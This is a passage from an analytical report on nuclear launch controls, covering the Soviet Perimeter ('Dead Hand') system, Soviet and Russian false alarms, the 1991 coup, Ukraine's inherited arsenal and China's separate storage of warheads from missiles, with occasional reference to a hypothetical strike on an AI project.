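This makes Perimeter a form of pre-delegation, with equipment to check whether the circumstances the leaders had in mind have arisen. Blair says the American version has less gadgetry and spreads launch authority more widely.

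Taken literally, the first three conditions produce these results:

| Situation | Authorised in advance? | Contact lost? | Nuclear explosions recorded? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm during a crisis | Yes | No | No | The leaders remain in charge and can wait |
| Surprise attack kills the leaders before they act | No | Yes | Yes | The reserve post has no authority to launch |
| Nuclear attack that the leaders survive | Yes | No | Yes | The leaders decide |
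| Conventional or cyber attack cuts communications | Yes | Yes | No | The reserve post may not launch |
| Nuclear attack kills the leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes | The reserve post can order a launch |

The second row shows a serious gap in a system meant to survive a surprise attack. If submarine missiles reached Moscow before anyone had sent the preliminary command, Perimeter would apparently stay off. It helps only if the leaders have had a few minutes' warning or have already authorised the post during a crisis. Blair writes in his paper from the late 1990s that the General Staff can activate Perimeter if the top leaders get no clear picture of an attack or fail to authorise retaliation in time. In Podvig's account, the preliminary command must come from the national leadership. If Blair is right, the gap is smaller, because the General Staff could meet the first condition without any politician's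 consent.

Leaders who survive an attack do not have to retaliate. Podvig reports from his interview with Khromov that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident.

The fourth row is the one relevant to an AI-related strike. Suppose a conventional or cyber attack cut the links to Moscow during a crisis in which the leaders had already authorised the reserve post. Its officers would have authority but no contact with the centre, and the published rules would require them to wait if no explosion had been recorded. It is unclear how reliably the detectors would distinguish a nuclear explosion from other events. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser in the Communist Party's defence-industry department, told Hines that the sensors responded to light, seismic shock, radiation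 "or" atmospheric density. If any one of these is enough, an earthquake or a very large conventional blast might register as a nuclear explosion. A conventional attack would be unlikely to do so if several signals have to coincide.

This would give an attacker little reassurance, because surviving leaders could still use the ordinary launch procedure. According to the 2001 chapter, Russia's military doctrine of the 1990s allowed a nuclear first strike in response to an attack on key parts of its early-warning or command network.

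### The automatic machine and the manned bunker

Perimeter's designers considered letting it launch automatically. Under the original plan, according to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander could switch on the Perimeter command post at the first signs of an attack. If the post received no order to stop within a set time, it would launch the command rockets by itself. Leaders could cancel the sequence after a false alarm, but if they were dead, it would continue. According to the chapter, the Soviet Union rejected this mode because it feared that nobody would be able to stop the sequence once it had started.

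An internal document is the best evidence that no fully automatic system existed in the mid-1980s. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military-industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The top command would have activated it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Belyakov would hardly have complained that a system already on duty was being neglected. Podvig, who published the passage in his Russian Nuclear Forces Project post, concludes that the idea never had enough support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in this mode.

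Kataev gives the most detailed account on the other side. He said that once the decision-maker at the centre has unblocked the mechanism, sensors launch each command rocket with no further human decision. Hines then asked whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, and Kataev answered that they were "definitely operational by the early 1980s". He may have meant only the command rockets, which could also be launched on a direct order. Hines wrote up the interview from notes, so the exact wording shouldn't be relied on heavily. It is also odd that Belyakov was still asking for an automatic system in 1985, since he seems to have run the department that Kataev had advised.

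Other former officials who gave interviews in 1992 and 1993 contradicted one another. Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that the leadership would switch on only in a crisis. It would then launch all the missiles automatically if it detected a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said that planners had considered automatic triggers and found them too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed such a system but that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

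The evidence that Perimeter had human operators comes mainly from Yarynich, who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. Hoffman describes them as deeply buried concrete spheres in which a handful of duty officers might have to decide whether to retaliate. Hoffman, Podvig and the 2001 chapter all describe people giving the final order. Together with Belyakov's complaint, these accounts make it most likely that the Soviet Union deployed a system with human operators.

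The popular idea of Dead Hand as a machine that needs no people owes much to Blair's article of October 1993. The next day The Independent described a "Doomsday machine" that could trigger a nuclear counter-strike after an attack had obliterated Russia's leadership, and mentioned Dr Strangelove. The phrase came from Blair, who had also written of warheads "launched automatically". But his article also says that the General Staff switches the system on and that a small team is present in the bunker.

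Blair, Hoffman and Podvig differ over what that team does. Blair writes that it carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the apparatus does the rest, and he later called the retaliation "quasi-automatic". In Hoffman's account, the officers have a real decision to make. Podvig thinks someone in the chain of command would still have to assess the whole situation, but he writes that the operators' degree of autonomy is unknown. The three accounts are not independent. Hoffman reports that Yarynich gave Blair key details before the 1993 article, and Podvig cites Yarynich's book for the conditions. The accounts are compatible if the officers' orders left them nothing to decide but the equipment still needed someone to operate it. The officers could then have refused to operate it, even if the regulations required them to.

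It is hard to guess whether the duty officers would have launched. Goldmanis (2015), in *The Soviet Nuclear Defense System*, a radio enthusiast's retelling of Hoffman's book, gives reasons on both sides. Officers who believed their country was gone might see no point in destroying another one, and nobody would be left to punish them for refusing. But they had trained to obey orders without question, and they would be sealed in a bunker without outside contact. Because the command rockets bypass the missile crews, these few officers might also be the last people able to refuse.

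### Whether certain retaliation lets leaders wait

Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who investigated Perimeter, argued in an interview carried by KPBS (2009) that the Soviet Union had built it to restrain itself. A leader who expects to die within ten minutes has a strong reason to fire on a radar warning, even though the radar may have picked up a flock of geese. If someone else can retaliate after the leader's death, the leader can wait to find out whether the warning is real. Thompson's sense was that Perimeter had made the world safer overall.

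The reasoning is sound for a leader who mainly fears that no launch order will get out. But Perimeter protects only the ability to send that order, not the missiles, so it would not have eased the "use or lose" pressure that Blair saw in the 1990s.

Kataev told Hines that leaders could also launch the command rockets directly if they had decided to fire but had too little time before impact for the normal procedure. Switching on the Dead Hand mechanism in a crisis removes a negative control when false alarms are most dangerous. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a nuclear crisis.

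No public record shows a Soviet or Russian leader holding back because of Perimeter. The system cannot explain Soviet restraint during the false alarm of September 1983 because, according to Hoffman, it was not yet on duty.

Any calming effect on Soviet leaders required only that they trusted Perimeter, so the system could be secret and still have that effect. But it could deter the United States only if the Americans knew about it, which is why Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity". Nobody told George Shultz, the American secretary of state when Perimeter entered service, and according to Thompson the Soviet Union did not tell its own arms negotiators either. Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to habit and partly to a fear that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system. An American planner who thought that one strike on Moscow would paralyse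 the Soviet force therefore had no reason to doubt it, and might have expected Moscow to launch early in a crisis for fear of that strike.

Podvig doubts that an explanation would have helped much. The Soviet Union never tried to describe its command procedures to the United States, and its 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met with considerable scepticism.

### Its present state

Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter exists but have said little else about it. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the same force, said in 2018 that the system might become ineffective if the United States withdrew from the treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, which it did the following year. Karakayev had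 a strong reason to advertise that killing Russia's leaders would not prevent retaliation. Yesin's remark is more interesting because he admitted a weakness, although it also served as an argument against the American withdrawal.

In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a social media post. President Trump responded on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's post was a threat, not evidence of how the system is configured.

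Outside accounts of the system after the Soviet collapse give little detail. In the late 1990s Blair reported that Russia was spending scarce money on upgrading Perimeter and digging deep command posts. The 2001 chapter mentions one inside Mount Yamantau in the Urals; it was apparently unfinished in 1997. In 2009 Thompson believed that the system still existed but was not on hair-trigger alert and mattered less than in Soviet times. No public source establishes whether the General Staff can switch it on without the president, whether an authorisation lapses when a crisis ends, or whether a later version has automated more of the decision.

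## The Soviet controls in false alarms, a coup and the break-up of the state

No public account describes a Soviet or Russian leader sending the preliminary command because of a suspected attack. But the controls have faced lesser tests: false alarms, a coup that cut the president off from his briefcase, and the collapse of the state that owned the weapons. Podvig writes that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent, so most of the evidence comes from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are publicly known.

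### The alert order that one division obeyed

In the mid-1970s a technical fault generated an order to put the Strategic Rocket Forces on combat alert. About thirty command centres received it, from the force's central command post down to the divisions. Officers at one division-level centre put their unit on alert. Officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

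The order would only have raised the forces' readiness. Yarynich, whose book is Podvig's source for the story, calls it a "preliminary command", but he uses the term in a different sense, as this order did not connect the launch system. The leadership would still have had to connect it and then send a launch order with the unblocking codes. The officers' own judgement stopped the process before it reached any lock or code.

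That judgement served negative control well, but it raises doubts about positive control. Nearly all the command centres disregarded an order that had arrived through the proper channel, and they might have disbelieved a genuine order too. Similar faults seem to have continued after the Cold War. In the late 1990s Blair cited reports of Russian command equipment switching itself to combat mode for no apparent reason.

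### The alarms of 1978 and 1983

On 13 January 1978 a senior party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the resulting alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979 the system made a similar mistake when operators were using the track of an American missile for calibration.

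Neither alarm set off the launch procedure. In 1978 the General Staff would still have had to call the leaders, who would then have had to agree to send the preliminary command. The 1978 alarm is much less famous than the 1983 one, but it may have come closer to meeting the technical conditions for a launch, because radars could generate the "missile attack" signal on their own and satellites normally could not.

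Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south-west of Moscow for the Soviet early-warning satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five. The alarm came only from the satellites. US-Soviet relations were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of the month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had his crew check the equipment and software. They found no fault, but he told the command centre above his that he thought the alarm was false.

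Petrov later gave several reasons. He doubted that the United States would attack out of the blue, and he expected any attack to involve far more than five missiles, launched from more than one base. The satellite system was new, and false alarms were common. According to a study by Chatham House, a London research institute, the computer had given the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he thought no warning could be that reliable in those conditions. He also had no confirmation from radar. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50".

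Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and another officer might have trusted it more. It's hard to say how much depended on him. At least three higher command centres, up to the General Staff's, still had to assess the warning before anyone could act on it. Podvig thinks the first alarm probably went automatically to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. If so, Petrov could not have stopped the warning from reaching the General Staff and could only tell them not to believe it.

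PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from a Russian research institute, plays down the incident much more. It relies on Vasily Lata, a retired general, who wrote that the satellite system was still on trial and was not connected to the control loop. The article also points out that Petrov changed parts of his story, such as whether he was allowed to use what the operators at the monitors saw. Those inconsistencies are a good reason not to rely on the details of any one interview. But Podvig writes that the military had formally accepted the system in December 1982, and that a high-level commission reported on the alarm to the defence minister. That seems a lot of attention for what the article calls a routine moment. The commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

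Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He thinks officers higher up would probably have recognised the mistake without Petrov, and that the leadership would at most have sent the preliminary command. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he wrote more confidently that someone would certainly have caught the error at some stage, but also that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack. The more cautious claim, that officers would probably have recognised the mistake, is easier to defend. If Blair was right about launch on warning, leaders who believed the alarm could have gone on to order a launch within minutes.

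### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched there, and it climbed to about 1,500 km in view of the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk. On the radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Some Russian accounts say that officers had been studying a scenario in which one missile explodes at high altitude to blind the radars before the main attack. In December, Norway had written to neighbouring governments about the launch, but the radar operators apparently never got the message.

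Everyone agrees that the radar detected the rocket and that an alarm followed, but they dispute how far the alarm went. In Blair's account, the command system began a countdown to a launch decision for the first time. It activated President Yeltsin's briefcase and set up an emergency conference with his advisers. About eight minutes passed before they knew that the rocket was harmless, which left a couple of minutes before the deadline for a decision. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals.

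Podvig thinks this probably did not happen. He writes that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and that there is some evidence of a demonstration staged for Yeltsin the next day. He cites a 2014 message from Blair for that evidence, so the man most responsible for the countdown story apparently passed on some of the best evidence against it. Blair seems to have had doubts much earlier, since the briefing notes printed with his late-1990s paper list the incident with the question "how serious?"

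Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts from both countries, and their disagreements don't follow nationality. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm automatically reached Yeltsin's briefcase but reportedly never reached the launch crews. Dvorkin, the retired general who thinks Russia kept the option of launch on warning, saw no danger in the incident. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, described it to Congress in 1996 as "not a full strategic alert", according to the Nuclear Museum.

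Several people had reasons to make the incident sound dramatic. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested that week that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. Two years later Izvestia reported that the warning forces had been resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces, and a well-handled alarm helped their case. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the Russian military maintained that the system had stopped the alarm as it should.

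Podvig's version looks more likely, although Moscow has never officially disclosed the details. In Blair's account, the alarm reached the leaders' conference call, while in Podvig's, warning officers dealt with it at a lower level. The disagreement matters less for the controls than it might seem, because in neither account did anyone send the preliminary command, which would have been the next step.

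So the false alarms are fairly good evidence of how Soviet and Russian officers treated a doubtful warning, but they provide hardly any evidence of how the later checks would work, because no alarm is known to have reached them. Nobody has seen the General Staff withhold unblocking codes from a frightened leader, or a missile crew refuse an order.

Some of the officers' scepticism also came from circumstances that could change. Podvig says they were sceptical partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, and partly because they had a low opinion of their own equipment. After a real attack on Russian soil, including a strike on an AI project, an officer in Petrov's position would have less reason to assume that a warning was a computer error.

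### The coup of August 1991

At 16:32 on 18 August 1991, the officers minding Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase lost their links to Moscow. They were working in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his holiday residence at Foros, in Crimea. A group of senior officials had decided to remove him, and the KGB, which ran the government's telephone lines, had cut the links. The best evidence for what followed is testimony that the plotters' prosecutors later published. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates much of it. The witnesses had an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved, but they were there and testified soon afterwards.

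The watch commander, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, reported the failure to General Valentin Varennikov, who had come to Foros with the plotters. Varennikov replied that the communications centre was supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours. When Kirillov asked a KGB general what was going on, the general told him it was none of his business.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division that looked after the president's link to the nuclear forces. He learned of the break soon after five o'clock, asked someone to look into it and went home as usual, according to The Moscow Times. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard about the coup on the radio and doubted the explanation. His superior then ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow, but he couldn't reach the crew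 until a deputy head of the KGB permitted the call. The crew flew out that evening with the terminal, its memory erased, and handed it to the General Staff.

During those days several experts feared that the plotters had everything they needed to launch nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) reported the view of Roald Sagdeyev, a former director of the Soviet space programme. He said that the chief of the General Staff could launch with two sets of codes, one held by Gorbachev and one by the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and he thought the plotters had probably taken Gorbachev's. Nothing in the later testimony suggests that anyone used Gorbachev's terminal.

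The other two briefcases belonged to Yazov, who was one of the plotters, and to Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev among the coup's supporters, but the Los Angeles Times printed a correction saying that nobody had established this, and Gorbachev denied it when he appointed Moiseyev defence minister after the coup. The plotters' acting president, Gennady Yanaev, should have received a backup terminal under the Soviet rules of succession, but Tsypkin finds no sign that he did. Tsypkin says Yanaev was drunk throughout the coup and the officers in charge of the strategic forces were in no hurry to connect him.

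The Moscow Times reports that Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper soon after the coup that none of the three briefcases would have worked, because he had replaced the codes during Gorbachev's isolation. Tsypkin, citing Yarynich, writes that operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining terminals after Gorbachev's disappeared. He also reports that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force had agreed to keep the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. Both accounts could be true, since the operators may have acted on Moiseyev's instructions, but Moiseyev was suspected of backing the failed coup and had a strong motive to claim the credit. These accounts make some official reassurances look doubtful. On 21 August the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, said the structure of military command had not changed "in any way", according to the Los Angeles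 Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991).

It is unclear whether anyone could have launched if all three briefcases were out of action. Boldyrev testified that losing the president's terminal disabled the whole system for controlling the strategic forces. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the defence industry, said the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. Boldyrev knew the equipment at first hand, but he may have been describing the normal procedure, while Maslyukov may have been describing other ways the General Staff could send an order. The chief prosecutor agreed with Maslyukov. In Blair's view, Yazov and Moiseyev held the power to launch for three days.

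To launch, senior officers would have had to connect the launch system without the lawful president and then release the unblocking codes. There is no evidence that anyone tried, and the plotters had no foreign enemy in mind. The coup therefore didn't test whether generals who wanted to fire could have done so.

The coup showed that the president's part in the system depended on people he did not control. The KGB could cut his line, and the General Staff could collect his terminal and, if Moiseyev told the truth, cancel the codes. Unblocking codes and remote command posts can restrain a missile crew or a divisional commander, but not the General Staff, which holds the codes and runs the posts. Tsypkin thinks the technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the arsenal, and that the weakness was political. In 1991 the main obstacle to the plotters was that several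 commanders doubted the coup would succeed.

Later Russian presidents made themselves harder to isolate. Yeltsin broke up the KGB, and by 2004 the president's bodyguards and government communications both belonged to a service that answered directly to Putin. These changes did not affect who holds the unblocking codes.

### Ukraine's inherited weapons

Even before the coup, Moscow had been withdrawing its smaller nuclear weapons from places where it doubted its control and might lose them. Viktor Yesin, later chief of staff of the missile forces, said in an interview that the withdrawals from Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics, Central Asia and the Caucasus began secretly in the late 1980s. In 1991 the Soviet command was still reassessing electronic locks for its nuclear weapons and relied on elite guard units with permission to open fire.

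It had not finished when the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads in Ukraine, along with 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles and some 2,600 tactical weapons. This was nominally the world's third-largest arsenal.

Moscow worried most about the tactical weapons, because of allegations that any field commander could use them. Those allegations remain unconfirmed, but General Yevgeny Maslin, who headed the 12th Main Directorate from 1992, said that Russia's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. In *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of Budjeryn's book, Sinovets infers from this that the tactical weapons in Ukraine probably had no such locks, or that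 Russian officials could not be sure they did. When Ukraine briefly halted the transfers in early 1992, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might be destroyed where they were.

The transfers resumed, and the last tactical weapons left by May 1992, partly because officers were used to obeying Moscow. Skipalskiy, a Ukrainian witness, told RFE/RL that some chains of command in newly independent Ukraine still led directly to Moscow, and that officers ordered to ship the weapons simply obeyed.

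The long-range missiles were a different problem, because they stood ready in their silos and Moscow could launch them. According to Budjeryn's book, President Leonid Kravchuk had a hotline for consultation but no link to the system that authorised a launch. He asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button" that would let him veto a launch, but they could not make it work. He could only hope that General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, would consult him before carrying out an order from Moscow. Ukrainian officials nevertheless told American diplomats that no missile could be launched without Kravchuk's order. As a description of the equipment, that is hard to believe, because the specialists could not make the blocking button work.

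Physical possession therefore gave Ukraine very little negative control over the ready missiles, but more over warheads in storage. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, writes that Ukrainian officials claimed in 1993 that only their own personnel ran the storage sites. Retired Russian officers later confirmed this to him, and said they had trusted their former colleagues to behave responsibly. Budjeryn suggests that Russia's 12th Main Directorate controlled the sites, and Pifer says he does not know how to reconcile the accounts.

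Not all the codes were in Moscow, according to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute. "Preplanned launch codes" remained in the missile army's underground command centres in Ukraine, while the authority to launch stayed in Russia. Crews may have needed these in addition to the unblocking codes, but the passage does not explain what the codes could do. Moscow also avoided sharing control partly by relying on the Ukrainians' unfamiliarity with nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inheriting the Bomb*. "They don't know how things work," Yeltsin said.

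A country with its own missile factories and plenty of time might learn to get past the locks on nuclear warheads. Senior Russian officers told TIME, apparently in 1993, that Ukraine was trying hard to break the codes on the warheads it held and would need six months to a year. They said it was especially interested in the cruise missiles and bombs, which were better suited to hitting Russia. The officers knew how the locks worked, but they also had a reason to make the danger sound imminent, because they wanted other governments to press Ukraine to disarm. Budjeryn argues that Ukraine's claim to own the weapons was never an attempt to keep a nuclear deterrent.

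The last strategic warheads in Ukraine reached Russia by June 1996, more than four years after Ukraine became independent, and there is no public evidence that anyone had broken a code. This is weak evidence that the locks were strong, since outsiders don't know whether Ukraine seriously tried to break them. Even the Russian estimate was that the codes would only cause delay, which is also what Wiesner had expected of the American locks. The delay left time for a settlement, and in January 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for security assurances, reactor fuel equal in value to the warheads' uranium, and American money to dismantle the missiles and bombers.

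## China's storage of warheads apart from missiles

The Soviet Union gave up separate storage for its long-range missiles in the 1960s, when it began filling silos with missiles that could fire at short notice. China continued to keep its warheads with different units from the missile crews, and only an order from the top of the Communist Party was supposed to bring warheads and missiles together. Since 2020, however, China has been building more than 300 new silos. The US government believes China wants to be able to fire from them before an incoming attack lands, which is very hard to do with the warheads in a mountain depot.

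China has never disclosed how many warheads it has and has disclosed little about where it keeps them. Outsiders have reconstructed its storage system from Chinese military publications, declassified American intelligence and satellite images. Much of what they write about the last few years also depends on statements by US officials who seldom publish their evidence.

### From the Qinling mountains to the launcher

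Most of China's nuclear missiles belong to the Rocket Force, the branch of the People's Liberation Army formerly called the Second Artillery. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes its nine numbered bases. Bases 61 to 66 each command six to eight missile brigades in different parts of the country. Base 67 looks after the central stockpile of warheads, and the other two deal with infrastructure and, it seems, with training and tests. According to a summary in The Washington Times (2024), a study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, places the central stockpile in Taibai County, in the Qinling mountains near the city of Baoji.

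Some warheads are in smaller depots at the regional bases. Each missile base has an "equipment inspection" unit that stores and transports the nuclear weapons meant for its brigades, and the base's logistics regiments may ship them onward by rail and road. For most brigades, warheads are probably mated to missiles at the base, but at the three new silo fields the brigade's own personnel probably do this on site. Kristensen and colleagues take these details from Matthew Bruzzese's 2026 study for the same Air Force institute and present most of them as uncertain.

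In the Soviet system, the 12th Main Directorate held the warheads and a different organisation held the missiles. In China, the depot guards, transport units and launch crews all seem to belong to the Rocket Force. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, separates them by controlling the central depots. It would release warheads to the brigades if China came under nuclear threat. Officers who wanted to fire without orders would need help from a depot, a transport unit and a brigade, but perhaps from nobody outside the Rocket Force.

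Kristensen and colleagues think China loses little by storing warheads apart from missiles. They expect a nuclear attack to follow a period of rising tension, and perhaps conventional fighting, which would give China time to mate the warheads with the missiles. China can also hide launchers in tunnels across large mountain ranges, so even a big nuclear power could not be sure of destroying them all.

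A strike on an AI project could come without a period of tension before it. Most of China's warheads would then still be in their depots, and China could not respond with most of its nuclear force until trains and trucks had moved them. How long that would take is not publicly known. The delay would give Chinese leaders time to find out what had happened, but foreign intelligence services might notice the movements and take them for preparations to attack.

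### The Central Military Commission and the stages of alert

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, and the Air Force institute concluded that he has ultimate authority over nuclear launches. It found that the regional commands China set up in recent years are probably outside the nuclear chain of command. A "Supreme Command" under Xi selects the targets from the Commission's joint operations centre in Beijing, and the Rocket Force generally only advises on them. The institute also located at least two other nuclear command centres, in Shanxi and Hubei provinces.

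China's official texts are consistent with this, though they give limited detail. In a report to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026, the government described its nuclear command as highly centralised and its procedure as "lean and efficient". It said that the forces keep a "moderate" level of alert in normal times and raise it on the Commission's order. Outsiders do not know whether Xi needs the agreement of another member of the Commission, or who would decide if he were dead or out of reach. Accounts of Russia's procedure do exist, though they disagree about how many briefcases have to send a code.

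The government first described its stages of alert in a 2008 defence white paper. In peacetime, China's missiles are aimed at no country. Under a nuclear threat they go on alert, partly to deter the enemy from attacking, and after a nuclear attack they strike back. Kristensen, in *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, interpreted the middle stage as when mobile missiles would disperse and crews would fit any warheads not already attached. The 2026 text describes much the same sequence.

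Analysts have pieced together a more detailed version with six levels:

1. Standing alert, the everyday condition.
2. Class 3 preparations: missile bases speed up their work for a launch and tighten security.
3. Class 2 preparations: the bases, including their air defences and ground crews, go to maximum readiness.
4. Class 1 preparations: designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives from the Commission.
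5. Preparatory order: units receive exact timings, mobile launchers enter their launch sites and silo crews do the last work before firing.
6. Formal order: the Commission authorises the launch.

At the fourth level, commanders still have to wait for the formal order, so this is not pre-delegation. The "preparatory order" has a similar name to Russia's preliminary command, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it also connects a physically disconnected launch system.

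The list omits the step that matters most for custody, when warheads leave the depots. That could happen at any of the three "preparations" levels. One of the main sources for the sequence dates from 2012, before the Rocket Force got its present name and most of its silos, although a 2024 study repeats the sequence. Outsiders have also had little chance to observe the levels in use, apart from an alert in 1969 that predates nearly all of this system. A force could not work through all six levels and still fire within half an hour of a warning. If China wants that ability, it will have to keep some units well above the first level day to day.

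### Code locks

Nobody outside China has shown whether its warheads carry PALs. The best-known story is that China asked the United States for help developing them. According to Cole (2001), in a brief item on the military news site StrategyPage, Chinese officials worried after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 that "military factions" might get control of some nuclear weapons. They made the request quietly, apparently in the 1990s, and Washington reportedly refused to share the technology.

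Cole gives no source, so this is thin evidence, but the story is plausible. China's leaders had just ordered the army into the capital and had reason to think about which units would obey. The United States also had reason to be cautious, because it would have been hard to explain a lock deep inside a weapon without discussing how the weapon worked.

If the story is true, China had no lock it was satisfied with at the time, but it has had about three decades since then to develop one. The 2008 white paper mentions measures to "avoid unauthorized and accidental launches" but does not describe them, so they could be guards, paperwork or the two-person rule rather than a coded switch.

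The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that in November 2025 China's National Defense University praised the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy for eliminating security measures that slowed command and control. These may have been anything from locks on weapons to log-in procedures on a computer network. But the praise suggests that at least some Chinese officers now see delay as a fault in the command system rather than as a useful part of negative control.

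### How many warheads are on missiles

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads and think it stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same total in its 2026 yearbook. In the yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China may have had a small number of warheads, "perhaps up to 34", with its operational forces in January 2026.

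These estimates do not conflict. Both have Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda as lead authors, and 34 is only about 5 per cent of 620. The 34 is an upper limit rather than a count. It is based on uncertain claims that a few mobile battalions may carry warheads during exercises, that some missiles in the new silos may do the same, and that one submarine may go on patrol armed. A submarine of the current type has twelve launch tubes, so one carrying a single warhead per missile would account for about a third of the 34. Kristensen and Korda draw partly on Pentagon reports and private conversations with US officials, so much of the evidence comes from one government.

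The counts are easy to misread because the sources use different words for different things. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) matches warheads to launchers one type at a time, which produces a third number.

| Word | Who uses it | Number | What it implies about where the warheads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | The Pentagon, in its 2024 report | Over 600 | Very little, since it covers the whole stockpile |
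| Assigned | Kristensen and colleagues, 2025 edition | 468 of about 600 | A launcher exists for the warhead, which may still be in a depot |
| Deployed | Kristensen and Korda | Perhaps up to 34 of about 620 | With operational forces, at least during exercises or patrols |

China has 320 missile silos in three desert fields at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that China has likely loaded more than 100 of them with DF-31-class missiles. Kristensen and colleagues could not confirm this. They searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading at any of the fields. They don't conclude that the Pentagon is wrong, because satellites pass overhead only at certain times and could miss loading. US intelligence may well have better images, but it has not published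 them.

Even if the Pentagon is right, a missile in a silo may not have a warhead on it. Kristensen and colleagues can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. This assignment is a way to account for the total, so a warhead that China made for a silo at Hami could still be stored in a tunnel near Baoji.

American forecasts of the size of China's arsenal have also been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. Because these were forecasts, they are only a mild reason to doubt a report that missiles are in the ground today.

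Satellite images show two underground complexes at Hami, finished in 2022 and 2023 with eight entrances between them, and another at Yumen that has been under construction since early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues think these could hold warheads, because the desert heat, dust and floods would make climate-controlled storage necessary. They have found nothing similar at Yulin. If the tunnels are warhead depots, warheads at Hami and Yumen would still be stored apart from missiles, but the separation would mean much less, because a warhead could be a short drive from its missile instead of more than a thousand kilometres away.

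For the mobile missiles, the main evidence is a passage in the Pentagon's 2024 report that described part of the force as being in "a heightened state of readiness" and the rest as having "separated launchers, missiles, and warheads". This implies that the first group keeps them together, although the passage, as Kristensen and colleagues quote it, does not state this. The report also described "high alert duty", for which a brigade assigns one battalion to be ready to launch rapidly. Kristensen and colleagues point out that a battalion can practise this without nuclear warheads, and suggest that the warheads for such units may be kept in nearby stores under the Commission's control.

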